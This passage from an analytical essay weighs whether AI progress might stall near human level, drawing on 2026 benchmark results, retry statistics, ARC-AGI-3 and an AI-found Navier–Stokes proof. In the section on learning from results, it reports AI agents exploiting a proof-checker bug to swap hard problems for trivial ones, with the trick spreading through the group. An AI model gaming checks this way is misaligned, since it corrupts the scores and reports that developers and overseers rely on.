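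The top five models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When Kelly and colleagues required consistent success across repeated tries and variants, the average fell to 85.8%. Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest, at 92.4%. Repeated chances to fail would produce most of the drop anyway, because four independent answers, each with a 97% chance of being right, would all be right about 89% of the time.

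The top five models also solved every family of questions at least once in four tries, so on these questions they mostly lacked consistency rather than ability. Errors in visual perception caused 73% of all wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with images than with text and symbols.

These results show that systems able to do advanced mathematics still fail at elementary tasks. They are weaker evidence of how often that happens in ordinary use, because Kelly and colleagues chose questions that a model had already answered incorrectly. They also don't suggest that progress on these failures has stopped, and Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* describes significant progress on the exam over the previous six months. Since much of AI research consists of text and code, poor vision in models would hinder it less than it would hinder a driverless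 car.

### Trying again

The main reply to the reliability argument is that an agent can try again. If each try succeeds half the time, the chance that seven independent tries all fail is 1 in 128, so at least one succeeds more than 99% of the time. A program that can recognise the good result therefore makes an unreliable agent reliable, though the extra tries take computing time.

Retrying works even better on parts of a task. Suppose a program checks each step of the 100-step task, where the agent succeeds at 99% of steps, and gives the agent a second try after a failure. Both tries fail on only one step in 10,000, so the chance of completing the task rises from 37% to 99%. The checker's accuracy then limits the success rate. If it catches only nine failures in ten, the chance of completing the task is about 90%.

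Both calculations assume that attempts are independent. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) notes that attempts may share a prompt, stored data or a hard task, and proves that such shared conditions can only reduce the chance of at least one success. In the extreme case, where an agent always fails the same tasks, retrying them gains nothing.

Actual agents fall between the extremes. *FinancialAuditBench* (2026) ran models eight times on each of its auditing tasks. The columns marked "if independent" are calculated from the single-run rate, assuming that all tasks are equally hard and that each run is independent of the others.

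| Model | One run | At least one success in eight | If independent | Eight successes in eight | If independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 69% | 87% | over 99.9% | 44% | 5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 66% | 82% | over 99.9% | 31% | 4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 44% | 76% | 99% | 13% | 0.1% |

Retrying helped GPT-6 Astra a great deal, but it failed all eight attempts at about a quarter of the tasks. For Claude Fable 5.1, the share of tasks solved stopped rising after the fifth try. Running the same agent again would achieve little on the remaining tasks, though a developer could send them to a different model, add tools or train on similar cases.

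A retry is also useless if nobody can tell that the earlier attempt failed. Models have been poor judges of their own work in the past. *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* (2026) describes a test in which the much older GPT-4 checked plans for stacking blocks. It accepted 38 of 45 invalid plans and rejected only 1 of 55 valid ones. The check therefore did little good, since 41% of the plans it approved were invalid, compared with 45% of all the plans. *The Ineliminable Anchor* points out that asking a model to reconsider can even turn a right answer into a wrong one.

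Automatic tests are more dependable, but they check only what someone thought to test. A March 2026 study listed in METR's *Notes* found that maintainers of software projects would have rejected about half of recent agents' code changes that had passed the projects' tests. An agent that retries until the tests pass may still produce code that the maintainers don't want.

So the reliability version of premise 2 is weak for proofs, well-tested code and other verifiable tasks, where developers can increase reliability by using more computing power. It is stronger where errors can't be undone, as in driving, or where good results are hard to recognise. AI research includes both kinds of work. A laboratory can easily rerun a failed program, but it can't afford seven attempts at its largest training run, and it may need months to find out whether it chose a good research direction.

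## Whether human level is a natural stopping point

Slow gains in reliability could hold AI back at any level of ability, so they don't explain why a stall would come near human level. The speed of passenger aircraft levelled off far above that of any bird, for reasons unrelated to birds. If AI levels off near human ability, the cause must involve people, and the best candidate is that AI learns from them.

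The limit would also have to fall between the abilities of a typical person and those of a leading researcher, since a model as good as the best experts could do frontier science.

### Learning to predict people

Pre-training rewards a model for predicting what people wrote, including their mistakes, so it seems the model can at best match the people it learned from. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) proved a version of this in *Transcendence*. In their idealised setting, several experts answer each question, and a learner with unlimited data reproduces the mixture of their answers exactly. The learner's expected score is then the average of the experts' scores, which can't be higher than the best expert's.

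The result changes if the model doesn't give each answer as often as the experts do. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word or move, and a setting called "temperature" controls how a program chooses among them. At a temperature of 1, the program picks each option with the probability the model assigned it. Near 0, it almost always picks the most probable one. Suppose that players find the best move in a position 60% of the time and otherwise make many different mistakes. A faithful copy of them also finds it 60% of the time, but a program that always plays the most common move finds it every time. This works like a vote among the players, in which the best move wins because the mistakes are split among many other moves.

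Zhang and colleagues tested this with small transformers trained on games from the chess website Lichess. For each model, they excluded players above a set rating and provided only the moves and results as text, without a board or the rules. At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 didn't surpass them. Zhang and colleagues link this to a lack of diversity in its data, since a vote among players helps only when they make different mistakes. The other two models stopped at about the same level, so their small size may also have limited them.

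*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025) adds two ways for an imitator to beat its sources. It can draw on each specialist in that specialist's own field, and it can combine pieces of knowledge that no single expert had put together. Both help explain why current models know more than any one person. The paper leaves out "skill discovery", in which a model learns skills that none of its sources had. Voting can't supply those skills, and it can't correct an error that all the sources share, such as the belief among physicists in 1900 that time passes at the same rate for everyone.

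Text also records facts that required no skill to write down. Anyone can copy a thermometer reading into a notebook, but predicting the reading requires an understanding of the weather. A perfect predictor of human writing would therefore know a great deal that the writers didn't. Actual models are far from perfect predictors, so this shows only that the training goal doesn't limit models to human level.

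### The abstraction barrier

The abstraction barrier would be a different reason for AI to stall near human level. According to Genewein and colleagues, Alexander Lerchner, one of the researchers behind DeepMind's *From AGI to ASI*, argues that computation alone can't discover basic new concepts, because an agent that experiences the world has to turn it into symbols first. His argument starts from the fact that a computer's circuits contain only voltages, which count as numbers or words because someone has decided what each voltage stands for. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026), a paper on consciousness and computation, calls whoever decides this the "mapmaker." On Lerchner's view, present models can surpass people only in speed and memory, because people supplied all their concepts.

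Even if symbols mean nothing to a computer, it is doubtful that this limits its performance, because the symbols can still be useful to the people who read them. A program that turned raw observations of the planets into a short, accurate law would have given astronomers a new concept, even if the astronomers had to supply the meaning. A more convincing argument for the barrier is that models trained mainly on text get little practice at forming concepts from observations.

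Tom Zahavy, also at DeepMind, makes a related argument about language models in *LLMs can't jump* (2026). Zahavy distinguishes three kinds of reasoning. Induction finds a general rule in many examples, deduction works out what follows from a rule, and abduction invents an explanation. Zahavy thinks a language model could plausibly do the deductive work of general relativity if given Einstein's assumptions, but couldn't come up with the assumptions.

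The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might* explains why Zahavy chose this example. Models typically learn by reducing the errors in their predictions, and Newton's physics made almost none. The one known exception was a tiny shift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers had blamed on a hidden planet. A system trained only to reduce errors might have done the same. But Einstein also knew that Newton's gravity, which acts instantly at any distance, conflicted with special relativity, which allows no influence to travel faster than light. Developers could reward a system for resolving such conflicts as well as for accurate predictions. Zahavy instead proposes giving models a simulated physical world to experiment in, so even on this account the limit applies to language models, not to machines in general.

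*The Socratic PAUSE* (2026) describes Zahavy's limit as still debated, because laboratory tests have confirmed some predictions from hypotheses generated by the AI system Co-Scientist. Zahavy could reply that models can already choose a plausible explanation of a familiar kind, as a doctor does when diagnosing a patient, and that the hard part is inventing a new kind of explanation.

However, few scientists ever invent a new kind of explanation. A system that lacked only this ability could still do most of the work of a good research laboratory. The barrier supports premise 3 only if better AI depends on ideas as new as Einstein's, but much past progress came from many small improvements to algorithms.

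### Models trained only on old texts

Genewein and colleagues imagine a model trained only on pre-Newtonian science, which fails to reach general relativity. This thought experiment is weak support for a barrier at human level, because nobody alive in 1680 could have reached the theory either. After Newton published his laws in 1687, it took 228 years, many scientists and much better instruments to develop general relativity.

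In February 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, suggested that a fairer test would be to train a model on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it finds general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. *The Einstein Test* (Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues, 2026) proposes a formal version, in which an expert committee would choose a past breakthrough and the system would receive a curated record of everything known before it.

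Researchers have begun to try this on a small scale, as 张 (2026) reports in *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* for China's Science and Technology Daily. Michael Hla, an independent researcher, trained a model called Machina Mirabilis on text from before 1900, then gave it observations such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. It once answered that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to the idea of light quanta. Most of its other answers failed, and it often just imitated the phrasing of old physics.

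A larger model, talkie, has 13 billion weights and learned from 260 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of English text from before 1931, before digital computers existed. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) tested whether it could learn to program from a few examples in the language Python, with 100 attempts at each problem. It solved only problems that needed a single line or a small change to an example. In one case, it turned a program that encodes a message into one that decodes it by changing a plus sign to a minus. Larger models of this kind did better, but the improvement was slow.

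These models are too weak to show much about the best current systems. When asked about 2026, talkie described steamships that cross from London to New York in ten days, according to The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks*, although the fastest liners of 1930 already crossed the Atlantic in about five. Poor scans are part of the problem. Levine and colleagues found that training on machine-transcribed old books was only 30% as efficient as training on the same books transcribed by people, or 70% after simple cleaning. They estimated that they could collect over a trillion tokens of old text, enough to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT of 2022. That model would still lack the long reinforcement learning that makes current systems good at mathematics and code.

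A success would also be hard to trust, because later knowledge leaks in through wrongly dated documents and modern introductions to old books. For example, some information about the United Nations and the division of Germany leaked into Talkie. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) checks for leaks with questions about 2,344 dated events, since a model that correctly answers questions about later events may have been trained on later text. Telling a modern model to ignore what happened after a certain date wouldn't solve the problem, because it doesn't reliably remove the knowledge (*Time Machine Experiments*, 2026).

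Another approach is to disguise the historical examples. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) gave an open model with 20 billion weights five pairs of competing explanations, three from the history of science and two invented, and asked which explanation in each pair reinterpreted the evidence in a new way. The model was right 87% of the time when the names were visible, but only 48% of the time, about the same as guessing, when they were disguised. This suggests that it mostly remembered the answers, although it still chose relativity over the older aether theory every time. The test covers only one small model and five cases, and it only requires recognising a new idea, which is easier than coming up with one.

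The most direct evidence for the barrier comes from simulated planets. 张 reports that Sendhil Mullainathan, a computer scientist at MIT, and colleagues gave a model data on many planetary systems that obeyed Newton's laws. The model learned something about the orbits, but instead of finding the law of gravity, it produced a different wrong law for each system. So a model can learn patterns without finding the simple rule behind them, at least when nothing in its training rewards simplicity. Mullainathan still thinks AI can come up with new ideas. He called AI's refutation of an 80-year-old conjecture by Paul Erdős a real conceptual advance that introduced some small new abstractions.

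*Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) proposes more tests in artificial worlds with hidden laws. Models could not have learned the answer from an old book, and researchers could use the strongest models. If AI found simple theories there but not in real physics, the obstacle might be that the remaining laws of physics are too complex or too hard to test.

### How wide the human range is

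In some games, computers have taken decades to move through the range of human ability, although people sometimes picture that range as a narrow band that machines would cross almost as soon as they reached it. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) found that computers took about 49 years to go from the level of a human beginner to beating everyone. AI Impacts also found that the same crossing took more than 30 years in Go, and that going from beginner to high professional level in the video game StarCraft took about 20 years. It found faster progress in image classification, where software took over 14 years to match an untrained person but only three more to match a trained one.

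Machines spent decades within the range of human ability at some tasks, but they kept improving beyond it. By 2020, chess programs had kept improving for 11 years after passing the best human players, and Go programs for three.

Years are also a poor measure of distance when the resources behind AI grow faster in some periods than in others. Genewein and colleagues say that computing power per dollar has grown about 1.5-fold a year for six decades. They estimate that effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by gains in algorithmic efficiency, now grows about tenfold a year. Growth of 1.5-fold a year multiplies computing power by about 400 million over 49 years. Tenfold annual growth produces the same increase in under nine years. Chess programs also benefited from better algorithms, so the equivalent period today would be longer than that, but it could still be much shorter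 than 49 years if general ability responds to computing power as chess ability did.

### Learning from results

AlphaZero, a DeepMind program from 2017, reached superhuman strength in chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi without studying any human games. It began with the rules and a neural network that played at random. The network suggested moves and estimated who was winning, and a search program used this output to look ahead. Because the search usually found better moves than the network did alone, DeepMind trained the network to predict the search's choices and the final results of the games. The improved network guided a better search, and the cycle repeated. The rules determined who won, so no human player's skill limited the training.

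Reinforcement learning on mathematics and code works on the same principle. Nobody has to know how to solve a problem as long as a program can check the solution. AI has recently proved results that mathematicians had tried and failed to prove, which shows that human performance isn't the limit here.

The method still has limits. If every attempt fails, the model has no success to learn from. If people judge the attempts, their judgement becomes the limit, though it may be well above what they can produce, since recognising a good proof or design is often easier than creating one. Genewein and colleagues also warn of an "evaluation problem", because nobody knows how to score general ability quickly and reliably once it exceeds the human level. In an experiment they describe, AI agents had to prove mathematical conjectures at a simulated conference. One agent found a bug in the proof checker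 that let it swap a hard problem for a trivial one, and the trick spread quickly through the group, so training on the checker's scores would have rewarded cheating.

AlphaZero also only partly answers the abstraction barrier. It can't have recombined human strategies, because it never saw any. But its designers gave it the board, the pieces and the rules, so people had already turned the game into symbols. A stronger counterexample would be a system that formed useful new concepts from camera images or instrument readings.

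### Many copies of a human-level system

DeepMind's report argues that AI could pass human level even if no single system did, because developers could run many fast copies that work together. Genewein and colleagues cite a rough estimate that the number of AI systems developers can run grows about 25-fold a year. At that rate, a developer who can run one system today could run more than 15,000 in three years.

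Human history supports this reply. People in 1915 had much the same brains as people in 1687, but together they knew far more, because they specialised and built on each other's work. A million fast copies of an AI as good as a competent researcher would presumably outdo any human institute on work they could divide up. Genewein and colleagues leave open whether most research and development can be divided up this way, or only a narrow set of tasks. They note that today's groups of AI agents gain mostly from working in parallel, and that their specialisation is often superficial.

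Copies of one model also tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose *n* copies estimate the same quantity equally well, and the correlation between any two copies' errors is *r*. Their average is as accurate as the average of this many independent estimates:

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

If the correlation between copies is 0.1, a million copies are only as useful as about 10 independent ones. Developers can reduce the correlation by training copies on different material or mixing models from different companies. The correlation matters less when a program can check the answers, because then only one of many attempts has to succeed.

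The reply is therefore stronger against the imitation argument than against the abstraction barrier. A large group can exceed its members by dividing up the work and correcting individual errors, but if no copy can form a new concept, adding copies won't help. Research taste falls in between. A group with poor taste could make up for it by trying thousands of research directions and keeping those that worked, provided that each trial took little compute. It couldn't do this for ideas whose value shows only in a very large training run.

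## What present model designs may lack

The strong form of premise 2, that the basic design sets a limit, can be tested. If more data, computing power or surrounding software closes a gap even once, the basic design wasn't what kept it open. Showing that the design is responsible for a gap takes a mathematical proof, or a long run of serious attempts to close it that all fail for the same reason.

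In practice, the test also needs a limit on resources. The 2025 forum essay *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling* cites a calculation by Toby Ord that increasing reinforcement learning by as much again as it has already grown would take five times the electricity the world generates in a year. A gap that closes only with that much electricity isn't architectural in the strict sense, but it could stall progress just as an architectural gap could.

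People also disagree about what counts as the same design. If a developer adds a part that rewrites some weights during use, some engineers will call the result a modified transformer and others a new paradigm. How long developers take to find such an addition matters more to whether progress stalls than what the result is called.

### How much a model can compute in one pass

Transformers have a proven limit on how many calculations they can do in sequence when choosing each word. A transformer passes the text so far through a fixed number of layers. Each layer does a vast number of calculations at once, but a calculation that depends on another's result has to happen in a later layer. The transformer can therefore do only about as many dependent steps as it has layers, however hard the question is.

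William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal (2023) showed in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* that a transformer can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰ in a single pass, which are problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve. Suppose someone shuffles five cups by swapping two at a time, and a model has to give the final order after reading the list of swaps. If a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is right, no transformer can do this in one pass for lists of every length. More training wouldn't help, since no setting of the weights would work. Extra layers would only let the model handle somewhat longer lists.

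A model can get past the bound by writing out its reasoning. If it writes down the order of the cups after each swap, it has one easy step to do at a time, and the program that runs it feeds every written word back in for the next pass. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2024), Merrill and Sabharwal proved that a transformer with enough written steps can solve any problem that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's length.

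So a network that can't solve a problem in one pass can sometimes solve it when software runs the network many times. Similarly, few people can multiply two six-digit numbers at a glance, but most can do it on paper. However, the second proof shows only that suitable weights exist, and training may not find them. Long chains of steps also take time and let errors build up.

### Learning that lasts

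Lasting memory is a more serious candidate. Developers can keep training a model on what happens after its release, but the same weights hold many skills, so changing them to store a new lesson can damage old ones. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. Jessy Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, taught a small model new facts and then tested its older knowledge. Its score on that test fell by 89% after ordinary training. When they changed only the few memory slots most specific to the new facts, the score fell by 11%, and the model learned the new facts equally well.

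A network can also lose its ability to learn. In *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023), Dohare, Sutton and colleagues trained a network on a long series of tasks, each requiring it to tell two kinds of picture apart. It got 89% right on an early task but only 77% on the 2,000th, about the same as a much simpler linear model. Regularly resetting a few little-used units preserved its ability to learn.

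Those remedies are modest changes to existing networks, which is evidence against an architectural limit. But both experiments were small, and neither shows that a leading model could keep learning through months of use.

Products mostly rely on text instead. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex handle long tasks. They keep the model's private reasoning in the conversation and replace the older part of the conversation with a summary when it gets too long, which is called "compaction".

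Summaries lose a lot of information over a long job. Suppose an agent's reading, reasoning and results total 50,000 tokens an hour. A context window of 175,000 tokens, the size OpenAI used in its tests, fills in three and a half hours. A working year of 2,000 hours produces 100 million tokens, so a summary that fits in the window has to leave out more than 99.8% of them.

An agent can avoid this loss by saving everything in files. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Alexis Fox and co-authors won a research prize for a system that keeps a complete history of what a model saw and did, and lets the model search it with code. The model still has to recognize when the history might contain something useful.

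The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel argued in 2025 that notes can't replace learning on the job. He compared the present method to teaching the saxophone by letting a beginner try once, then replacing that student with another beginner who gets written instructions, so that nobody learns to play however good the instructions become. Patel put even odds on AI learning on the job as well as people by 2032. He expected a sudden jump in capability when it did, because copies of a model could pool what they had learned in different jobs.

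If Patel is right, an agent's work should stop improving soon after it starts a job, even with a large context window and well-kept files, while a new employee's keeps improving for months. The natural test is to follow one agent through one job for a year, and shorter tests give only hints. Laurente-Ticong's *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* describes a test from November 2026 in which nine models controlled a simulated humanoid robot. Each model had five practice runs at a task and could save instructions for itself before the testers changed the room layout and lighting. GPT-6.2 Astra earned full marks for playing a toy piano, but no model got any laundry into the washing machine. Grasping may be hard to convey in written instructions, as in Patel's comparison. But the test doesn't isolate the effect of the saved instructions, because every model had them.

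Developers can also make lessons last by training them into the next model, though this is slower. OpenAI released GPT-6, GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2 within eleven weeks, according to the dates in ARC Prize's *Results*. Retraining suits lessons that many customers need, but it is an expensive way to teach a model how one office files its invoices. An AI laboratory could train each new model on records of its own experiments, so a lack of continual learning might hold back ordinary work more than AI research.

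### How many examples a model needs

Models learn from far more material than people do. A child encounters fewer than 100 million words by age 13, according to the estimate behind the BabyLM challenge, a contest to train models on child-sized amounts of text. Meta's Llama 3, released in 2024, was trained on more than 15 trillion tokens.

*AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling* uses StarCraft II to compare how much practice AI and humans need. DeepMind's program AlphaStar first imitated recorded human games and then played against itself for 60,000 years of game time. Even someone who played 16 hours a day from birth to age 35 would have only about 23 years of practice, so AlphaStar needed more than 2,500 times as much.

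The central point of the essay, originally titled "Frozen skills aren't general intelligence", is that the world keeps changing. Some top players suspect that AlphaStar's win rate levelled off because the best players, only 200 in each region, met it repeatedly and worked out how to beat it. A program with frozen skills might win a best-of-five match against a professional but lose a series of 100 games over a month. Research changes more than most occupations, so the essay concludes that a system that can't adapt from little data can't do research as people do.

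The StarCraft comparison is partly unfair because a human beginner already knows what a soldier, a wall and a shortage of money are. AlphaStar lacked this knowledge, but a language model is trained on text about all three.

Copies of a model can also make up for inefficient learning by dividing the practice among themselves. If a person takes ten years to learn a job and a model needs 2,500 times as much practice, the total is 25,000 years. A million copies practising at human speed could complete it in about nine days, and every later copy would start out trained. But this works only where practice is plentiful, as in mathematics, code and computer games. The essay's counterexamples are psychotherapy and closed-door negotiations, which people rarely record. Research taste may be another, because there have been few training runs at the largest scale. A model that needs thousands of examples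 to learn which ideas work at that scale would not have enough.

If the inefficiency came from the architecture, newer models would need about as many examples of an unfamiliar task as older ones. The ARC-AGI tests try to measure this by giving a system few or no examples of rules it hasn't seen. *ARC Prize 2025* (January 2026), the organisers' technical report, held that models' reasoning was still limited by what their training had covered. Much smaller systems have since done well on ARC-AGI-2, where GPT-5 scored 10%. Faisal reports 35.69% on its public leaderboard for a model with only 76 million weights, trained from scratch. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger, 2026) reports 13.33% on the public puzzles for a program with no neural network. That program has built-in pattern-matchers, so part of its efficiency comes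 from human knowledge about puzzles.

### ARC-AGI-3, from under 1% to 100%

The ARC-AGI-3 games are the closest thing to a direct test of the frozen-skills argument. The ARC Prize Foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains that the games come without instructions, so the player has to work out both the goal and the rules. The games avoid language and outside knowledge, and people can solve all of them.

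The score measures how few actions a player needs. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, the formula for each level is

(human actions / AI actions)²

with a maximum of 1. The human figure at launch came from the second-best of ten first-time players. If that person needed 10 actions and the model needs 100, the model gets 1%. Reasoning between actions costs nothing. The human standard is demanding, and OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%.

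When the test came out in March 2026, the best model scored 0.37%. A model that solved every level with five times as many actions as the human player would have scored 4%, so even the best model left most levels unfinished. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* describes what went wrong in 160 later runs by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The models identified what single actions did but couldn't combine these observations to work out how the game worked. In one game, Opus 4.7 had found by step six that one action turned a container and another poured paint, but it never worked out that it had to line up the container to copy a target image. The models also mistook new games for familiar ones such as Tetris and Breakout.

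Scores since May 2026, from The Decoder, ARC Prize and Faisal, make it much harder to believe that these failures are signs of a missing component, though that was a reasonable interpretation at the time.

| Model | Date (2026) | Standard set-up | Adapted set-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | March | 0.4% | – |
| GPT-5.5 | May | 0.4% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | – |
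| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

The adapted set-up followed a dispute in July. OpenAI looked into GPT-5.6 Sol's low score and found two causes in the testing software. After every move, the software discarded the model's private reasoning, so the model had to work out the game again from a record of past moves and brief notes. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the software also dropped the oldest part. Keeping the reasoning and summarising the old history raised the model's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, while the model produced a sixth as much output.

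ARC Prize now publishes results for both its standard set-up and an adapted one, which makes the same two changes and contains no hints about any game. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, with reasoning effort set to "none", GPT-6 Astra scored 35.2% in the standard set-up and 96.7% in the adapted one. Maximum reasoning effort raised the standard score only to 62.7%. Access to its earlier work evidently helped the model more than extra thought about each move.

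General-purpose software closes the 30-point gap between GPT-6.2 Astra's two scores, so the gap is not architectural by the test for an architectural limit. ARC Prize still has good reasons to keep the standard set-up, which lets it compare companies' models on equal terms. It also believes that a future AGI should manage with only the notes it chooses to write. The standard score therefore partly measures how well a model takes notes.

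Software written for a particular game is different, because it can contain the programmer's own solution. The Decoder reports that with one such program, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a known game and 0% on an unfamiliar one. Strands Agents, which makes open-source software for running agents, claims that Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95% with its system, compared with the model's official 30.2%. If that result holds on games the engineers hadn't studied, software could also supply most of what Opus 5 seemed to lack in July.

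The rise in the standard set-up, from under 1% to more than 70% in eight months, came from new models. Their makers keep many design details secret, so outsiders can't rule out that one of the models contains something new. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) complained that people know little about how the model works. The winning systems in the 2026 ARC Prize contest partly avoid this problem because they are all open source and run offline. The best of them scored 72.56% on ARC-AGI-3, according to Faisal.

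Practice on similar games may explain some of the progress. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5 improved much less over Opus 4.8 than it had on ARC-AGI-3. In one Witness game with familiar mechanics, it stated the hidden rules before its first move. In another, which combined rules in a less familiar way, it scored below Opus 4.8. If practice does explain the progress, that hardly matters for the architectural question, where more data is a permitted remedy, but it matters a great deal for the frozen-skills argument, because a model that needs practice on every genre of game hasn't learned to adapt to new kinds of task.

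Even so, GPT-6 Astra adapted quickly within each game. In the adapted set-up, ARC Prize found that it used fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. It invented a compact notation for the rules and the state of play, including the player's position, direction and items. A model can evidently learn an unfamiliar system from little experience by writing down what it finds, without any change to its weights.

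The games are short, however. Human testers attempted about nine in a 90-minute session, so each game tests roughly ten minutes of human learning, with fixed rules and a definite goal. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) finds in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what its user wanted. ARC Prize plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027 to test whether systems can create new ideas.

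### Seeing and handling the world

The ARC-AGI-3 software sends each frame to the model as text, so a perfect score is not evidence of good vision. Poor vision remains a weakness, and it caused most of the wrong answers on Humanity's First Exam. It can also look like poor reasoning. Khoja and Hiscott describe an engineer who enlarged puzzles from an earlier ARC test without changing their logic. People would barely notice the difference, but the models did much worse.

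Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks the problem is how models learn. A language model can assign a probability to every possible next word because its vocabulary is limited. But nobody can list every possible next frame of a video, and most of the detail, such as the exact movement of leaves, is unpredictable and unimportant. LeCun therefore wants systems that predict an abstract summary of what will happen next instead of every pixel. He estimates that a four-year-old has taken in about 10¹⁴ bytes through the eyes, comparable to all the text used to train the largest language models. If so, children may not learn from less data than models do, and text may be a poor substitute for watching the world.

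Scores on the spatial tests that Khoja and Hiscott collected have risen steadily, although intuitive physics was still close to chance in 2025. An architectural limit on vision would have kept scores flat as developers trained models on more images. The robot results are also mixed. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 71 out of 100, compared with 46 for GPT-6 Astra, but in 90 attempts to load a dishwasher, the nine models together placed only five dishes in the rack.

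Some failures also come from the software between the model and the robot. Laurente-Ticong reports a separate experiment by Robocurve, in which Astra directed physical robot arms to stand three bottles upright. With the original controls, Astra succeeded in 5 of 10 attempts. After the researchers let it adjust the arms' speed and send several commands at once, it succeeded in all 10, and the median time fell from 16.6 to 4 minutes.

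### Gradual change or a new design

LeCun is one of several prominent researchers who expect that human-level AI will need a different approach. Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, called language models a dead end in 2025. He argued that they learn what a person would say but have no goal of their own, so nothing that happens in the world can prove them wrong. He wants agents that learn continually from the results of their actions, with no separate training phase.

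In an interview with Patel that November, OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever made the narrower complaint that models generalise far worse than people. He said the field had to return from scaling to research. He expected the present approach to keep improving for a while and then stall, and guessed that a system able to learn as well as a person was 5 to 20 years away. He also thought AI companies could earn enormous revenue during a stall, which is close to the conclusion of the four premises.

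Others expect present designs to acquire the missing abilities one at a time. Dario Amodei, whom Khoja and Hiscott quote, suggested training models specifically to learn from a long context, or updating their weights while they work through it. Genewein and colleagues support this view with the history of algorithmic efficiency, where most gains came from many small changes rather than breakthroughs like the transformer. But they consider it equally possible that the current paradigm will reach natural limits by the end of the decade.

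For nearly a decade, Marcus had argued that AI needs explicit symbolic models of the world, with objects and rules that a program can manipulate. Many people took this to mean that neural networks needed a separate component, but GPT-6 Astra writes such models itself as it plays. Marcus regards this as vindication and says the key unknown is how robust the ability is. Whether or not this vindicates him, the absence of a component from a network's design is weak evidence that the whole system can't do what that component would do.

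Continual learning might arrive in the same way, through better notes and training, or it might need new mechanisms inside the network. Those wouldn't necessarily take long to develop. In January 2022, researchers at Google showed that language models solve harder problems if they write out their reasoning. Less than three years later, in September 2024, OpenAI released o1, which it had trained to reason this way. This is only one precedent, though, and researchers could test the idea cheaply on models they already had.

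## Frontier science: solved problems and open-ended research

Frontier science is the usual example of what AI would still be unable to do if progress stalled. In 2026, AI solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics, but agents failed badly when researchers asked them for an ordinary research paper. Any account of the missing 5 to 10 percent has to explain both results.

### Navier–Stokes

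The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to the motion of fluids such as air and water. For about 90 years, nobody knew whether a smooth three-dimensional flow could develop a singularity, where the speed grows without limit in a finite time. In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute made this question one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each with a $1 million reward.

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that a singularity can form. A smooth outside force acts on a fluid at rest and produces a vortex that spirals inward, stretching and speeding up as it shrinks. Several terms in the equations grow without limit, and they must cancel precisely enough to keep the outside force smooth.

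At the start of September, OpenAI gave a new internal model all the open Millennium problems. For Navier–Stokes, some groups of agents tried to prove that flows always stay smooth, and others tried to prove that they can break down. Nearly 100 agents solved a related problem about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity, in roughly 50 hours. Staff then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes, gave them the Euler solution and shared the most useful ideas between groups. A group of about 10,000 agents found the proof about 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write it in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof.

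Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that people still have to confirm that the Lean statement means what mathematicians intended. It also traces the proof's main strategy to Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had built singularities by combining infinitely many well-behaved solutions. The outside force in their version was too irregular for the prize problem, but the AI agents found a way to make it smooth.

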